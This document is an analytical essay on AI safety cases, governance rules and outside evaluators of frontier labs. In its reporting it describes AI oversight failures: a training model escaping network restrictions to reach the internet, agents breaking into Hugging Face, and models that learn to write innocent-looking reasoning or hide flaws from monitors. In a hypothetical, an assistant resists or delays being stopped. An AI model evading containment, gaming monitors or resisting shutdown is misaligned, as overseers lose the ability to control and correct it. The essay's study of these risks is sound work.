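In the bottom row, three checks are no better than one. A fourth would help only if it didn't rely on the shared assumption. Measuring each check separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each check's sensitivity is 60% in every row. To detect it, the developers have to run all the checks on the same flawed models and see which models get past all of them. The exercise in which Anthropic's audit failed but its monitoring succeeded is evidence of this kind. It suggests the two don't share that particular blind spot, though it involved only one model.

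A shared weakness does the most damage when checks are supposed to back each other up. In the small case for the office assistant, every subclaim has to hold, so it is no worse for several to fail together than separately. The danger there is that the developers will answer the defeater in one row and forget that it also applies in another.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method behind it. They mainly object that most AI safety cases focus on the decision to deploy. An airliner is safe to fly because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument for its safety. They say no other safety-critical industry would accept a case based only on testing the finished system. A case should begin before development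 and continue until the system goes out of use.

For the office assistant, the developers would have to record why they chose to reward stopping, how they addressed the risk that rewards for finished jobs would undermine it, and who will repeat the trials after each update. This record would probably strengthen the second row of their case, which is weak because it currently depends on a brief statement about training.

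Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards too narrow. One influential paper defines catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected harm reaches that level, and who decides when it does. By that standard, a model that flatters people in ways that damage their mental health might never count as a hazard.

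The criticism fits the debate sketch, which is mostly about training, better than Anthropic's report, which also covers internal use and monitoring. A narrow scope can also be reasonable if the case states it and someone else deals with the other harms. Feakins and colleagues' example is itself about catastrophe, and considers deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. It lists controls during development, deployment and later use, so it covers more of a system's life than most AI safety cases. But its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular system, so it shows how to organise a case without showing that anyone could complete one.

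### Confirmation bias and false precision

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for reasons it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years must be safe. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that only confirm what everyone already believes.

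Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about AI companies. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues add that an explicit argument helps reviewers find its weak points, but they concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. A blank box like those in the debate sketch gives some protection against bias, as long as the company will delay a release because of one.

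Numbers can make a safety case look stronger than it is. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. By the rule of three, a developer relying only on a system's record would need 30 million years of operation without such an event to show that the system is below this limit. The developer could instead claim to have three independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 250, so that all three would fail together about 1 time in 16 million. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause disables all three when they are needed to prevent a catastrophe, that estimate is too low by a factor of more than 10,000.

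Survey results can create the same impression. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of an earlier Anthropic report, which did not cover Mythos Preview. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The survey's results were hard to rely on, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

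Anthropic avoids false precision by describing the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", but that makes the conclusion hard to test. In its section on observations that could change the assessment, Anthropic says that many findings could make key parts of it inapplicable to a later model, but doesn't name a result that would have raised the estimate for this one. The developers of the office assistant could be more specific by agreeing to withdraw their case if a single replayed job shows the assistant discouraging staff from stopping it, or if a model with a planted flaw gets past all their checks.

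## Independent checking and the decision to accept

The agreement to withdraw the case is worth little if only the developers see the replayed jobs. They have already told the company that the assistant never discourages anyone from stopping it, and they would be the ones deciding whether it had. Someone outside the team has to be able to examine the evidence and reject it.

How much evidence someone should ask for before accepting a proposed alignment method depends on what happens if they accept it. A researcher might spend six months on the method, a developer might train a model with it, and a company might deploy that model.

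### Three decisions

A proposal can deserve research even if it will probably fail. Suppose a method for letting staff stop an AI assistant has a 5% chance of working, finding out would cost $200,000, and a working method would be worth $10 million. The expected value of the research is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000, which is more than it costs. But a 5% chance that staff can stop the assistant is too low to justify installing it.

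The proposal needs more evidence before it is used in training, because a model can do harm before release. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration fault to get past its network restrictions and reach the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Training can also destroy evidence that developers will need later. If they reward the office assistant whenever a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its written reasoning, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning. A clean report from the monitor would then mean very little. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from 28 September 2026, addresses this problem by advising developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express.

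The table lists the evidence to expect at each decision. "Synthesis" marks a recommendation that combines several lines of work and is not based on any single published standard.

| Decision | Evidence to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Take the proposal seriously as research | Conjectures labelled as conjectures, a list of uncertainties, and disclosed conflicts of interest | Navaie |
| | A mechanism that critics can attack, and the counterexamples they have already tried | Synthesis |
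| Use it in training | A written safety case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring | OpenAI |
| | Independent replication or attack, a red-team report and an audit of the uncertainties | Navaie, for claims about catastrophic or deceptive failure; applying this to training is synthesis |
| | At least one check that plays no part in training | Synthesis |
| Rely on it in deployment | All eight principles of Navaie's code | Navaie |
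| | Tests of the exact version in its conditions of use, a person who can halt it, and a list of results that would end the approval | Synthesis |

### Navaie's code and its pilot

A paper scores 0, 1 or 2 on each of Navaie's eight principles. It gets 2 only if a reader can verify that it meets the threshold, 1 for a partial effort and 0 for nothing of substance. A scorer who hesitates between two scores should give the lower one.

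| Principle | What earns a 2 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough code and data for real scrutiny, or a list of what the team withheld, why, and how others can get access |
| Full reporting | Failures alongside successes, all funding and conflicts of interest, and a working system for corrections |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | Measurable criteria for success and at least one test of robustness |
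| Independent verification | Another team has replicated or attacked the central claim, or others are using a release designed for such attacks |
| Care of materials | Versioned releases with a permanent identifier, a licence and someone responsible for maintenance |
| Red-teaming | A threat model, systematic tests, and a report of what worked and what didn't |
| Uncertainty accounting | A register of assumptions and possible failures, with findings that would overturn the claim |
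| Decision relevance | What the claim does and doesn't imply, when to rely on it and when to revisit it |

The thresholds don't fully match the duties Navaie lists elsewhere in the paper. The fourth duty is to commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, but a team can earn a 2 with a release package that others have only begun to use. The eighth duty is "epistemic hygiene", which includes appointing devil's advocates, but the scoring replaces it with decision relevance.

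Different raters can at least apply the scheme consistently. On eight alignment papers, their agreement was κ = 0.79, where

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For example, raters who would agree on 43% of scores by chance and actually agree on 88% have a κ of 0.45/0.57, or 0.79. This agreement doesn't show that papers with high scores are more often right.

In a separate pilot, Navaie looked for simpler signs of good practice in ten alignment papers. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One met the standard for transparency, and one for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

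The 95% interval for that last rate runs from 0 to 27.8%. Navaie used Wilson's method, which for zero cases in *n* papers gives an upper limit of

*z*²/(*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96.

For ten papers, the upper limit of the interval is 3.84/13.84, so independent verification could occur in about 28% of alignment papers. Navaie nevertheless concludes that it can't be common. The interval accounts only for chance, not for an unrepresentative sample or mistakes by the one person who coded the papers. Navaie presents the figures as indicative and is extending the study to at least 30 papers, with a second coder.

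The measure also misses most replications, because other teams usually replicate a result after it is published, too late for the original paper to cite their work. The pilot therefore shows how rarely researchers get outside verification before they publish. Measuring how often anyone checks the claims at all would require a search of the later literature.

### What developers require of themselves

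In its guidelines, OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It says it is still working towards full safety cases. The guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

In the review 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

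The dissenting report is a sensible protection against confirmation bias. The vetoes help too, but they can also block sound runs. Suppose each of three leaders notices a serious flaw half the time, independently of the others. At least one of them will then veto an unsafe run 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). If each also wrongly vetoes one sound run in ten, the company loses about 27% of its sound runs (1 − 0.9³), and the leaders will feel pressure to use the veto less. The leaders also work for the same company and read the same document, so they are likely to miss some of the same flaws.

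OpenAI has built part of this process into its software. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room checks that each job still has permission to run, and can cut off its output within 35 seconds. This makes it harder for a researcher to run a job without an approved case, though the software can't check the quality of that case.

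OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves to each new stage. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment. Once its staff start using a model, alignment tests and close monitoring matter more, and a public release also needs protection against misuse. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which shows that this process can stop a model from advancing.

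It is harder to tell what would count as enough evidence to proceed. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That statement lists activities but does not specify a result that would have kept the run on hold.

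In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models cross each threshold. Anews reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

To place the thresholds, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *i*th piece of a text probability *pᵢ*, and there are *N* pieces, then

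perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower values are better. But perplexity also depends on how a model divides text into pieces, which varies between models. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, so that −Σ ln *pᵢ* is 1,000 for both. If one divides the passage into 400 pieces and the other into 500, their perplexities are about 12.2 (*e*^2.5) and 7.4 (*e*²).

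Laboratories could correct for this by agreeing on a text and counting characters instead of pieces, but other problems would remain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

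Other developers organise the decision differently. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares three companies' policies at the time. Anthropic's policy called for an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. High-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, internal councils reviewed the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group assessed models and reported to the company's leaders and a board committee.

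In all three, the company decided what level of risk was acceptable. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it covered included conditions for halting development but stated only an intention to explore outside oversight.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would tolerate. The scores predate OpenAI's rules on training, which would probably raise its governance score but still don't quantify the risk it would tolerate.

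### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce and report serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks them to write a report for the EU's AI Office that is close to a safety case with its main defeaters. In it, the developer explains why the model's risks are acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and whether outsiders had a say in the decision.

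The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer's model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it has to justify them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators took part, though they can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier California bill would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

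These rules apply less to the decision to train. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. The framework's risk process applies to models that the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases, when a model might get around oversight. The September guidelines on training are therefore mostly OpenAI's own rules, which it can change.

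Navaie argues that an organisation could comply fully with the European code and the main international standards and still produce research that scores badly on the eight principles. This claim is plausible for analysis plans and registers of uncertainty, which the code doesn't require for each study, but less fair for outside evaluation, which the code does ask for. Navaie's comparison cites articles of the AI Act instead of the code's own commitments, so it misses some of the detail.

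Courts can also demand evidence after something goes wrong, and unlike invited evaluators, they can order a company to hand over documents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general says the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No trial has yet tested that claim.

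### The dispute over outside evaluators

In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that OpenAI's employees have. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. thezvi collects the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
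| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

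Everyone involved accepts that outsiders now have more access than before. The evaluators can work with training checkpoints, unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour, which they couldn't get by testing a public product. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site and study how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR can set its own priorities within the run.

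Critics say the pilot still falls far short of Altman's promise. In October, METR had described the ideal as access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Under the pilot, OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

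Access to people is just as contentious. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages, and that employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak with employees it hasn't approved, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

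Employees also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to share will probably tell an evaluator less.

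OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will often know that something is missing, which is much better than having an incomplete report that looks complete. Transluce's restriction is more serious, because a company's most capable models may be the ones that only its own staff use.

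Navaie's code would send such disputes to a committee with at least one independent safety reviewer. The committee would decide what to withhold, sign a public record of the decision and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee, at least half of whose members would be new.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers routinely give companies such a delay, usually with a deadline, so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. A misaligned model is harder to fix because further training might teach it to hide the behaviour from the test that detected it. The evaluator's report should therefore still describe the original finding and explain how the fix was checked.

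The evaluators' independence from the company is also in question. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. People with the right skills are scarce, so some movement between evaluators and the company is unavoidable. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods help if they are long enough to stop an evaluator from writing a report with a job offer in mind.

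Payment can distort an audit even when nobody intends to cheat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal standard, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. AI evaluation is also less routine than measuring smoke, so an auditor chosen at random might lack the skills.

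The case for embedding evaluators is that some questions can be answered only with inside access. For example, Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, which nobody can find out by testing the finished product. Even with access, the work takes time. METR and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

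The argument against these assessments is that a narrow one can give a company more credibility than it has earned. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, though thezvi considers this check the main job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI also helps set the scope and may later interpret it narrowly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Apollo's head of research has complained that OpenAI now interprets the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. An inspector with legal powers would not need the company's consent, but few governments have people who could do the work today.

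A company deciding whether to accept the office assistant can account for an evaluation's narrow scope in its calculations. Suppose an evaluator would find 60% of the flaws in whatever it examines, but sees only one of ten equally risky parts of the training. It then has a 6% chance of detecting a flaw somewhere in the training. If it never raises false alarms, a clean report lowers a 20% probability of a flaw to only 19%. The narrow scope does not weaken a bad report in the same way. If the evaluator finds that training rewarded the assistant for delaying shutdown messages, the company should reject the claim, however little else the evaluator saw.
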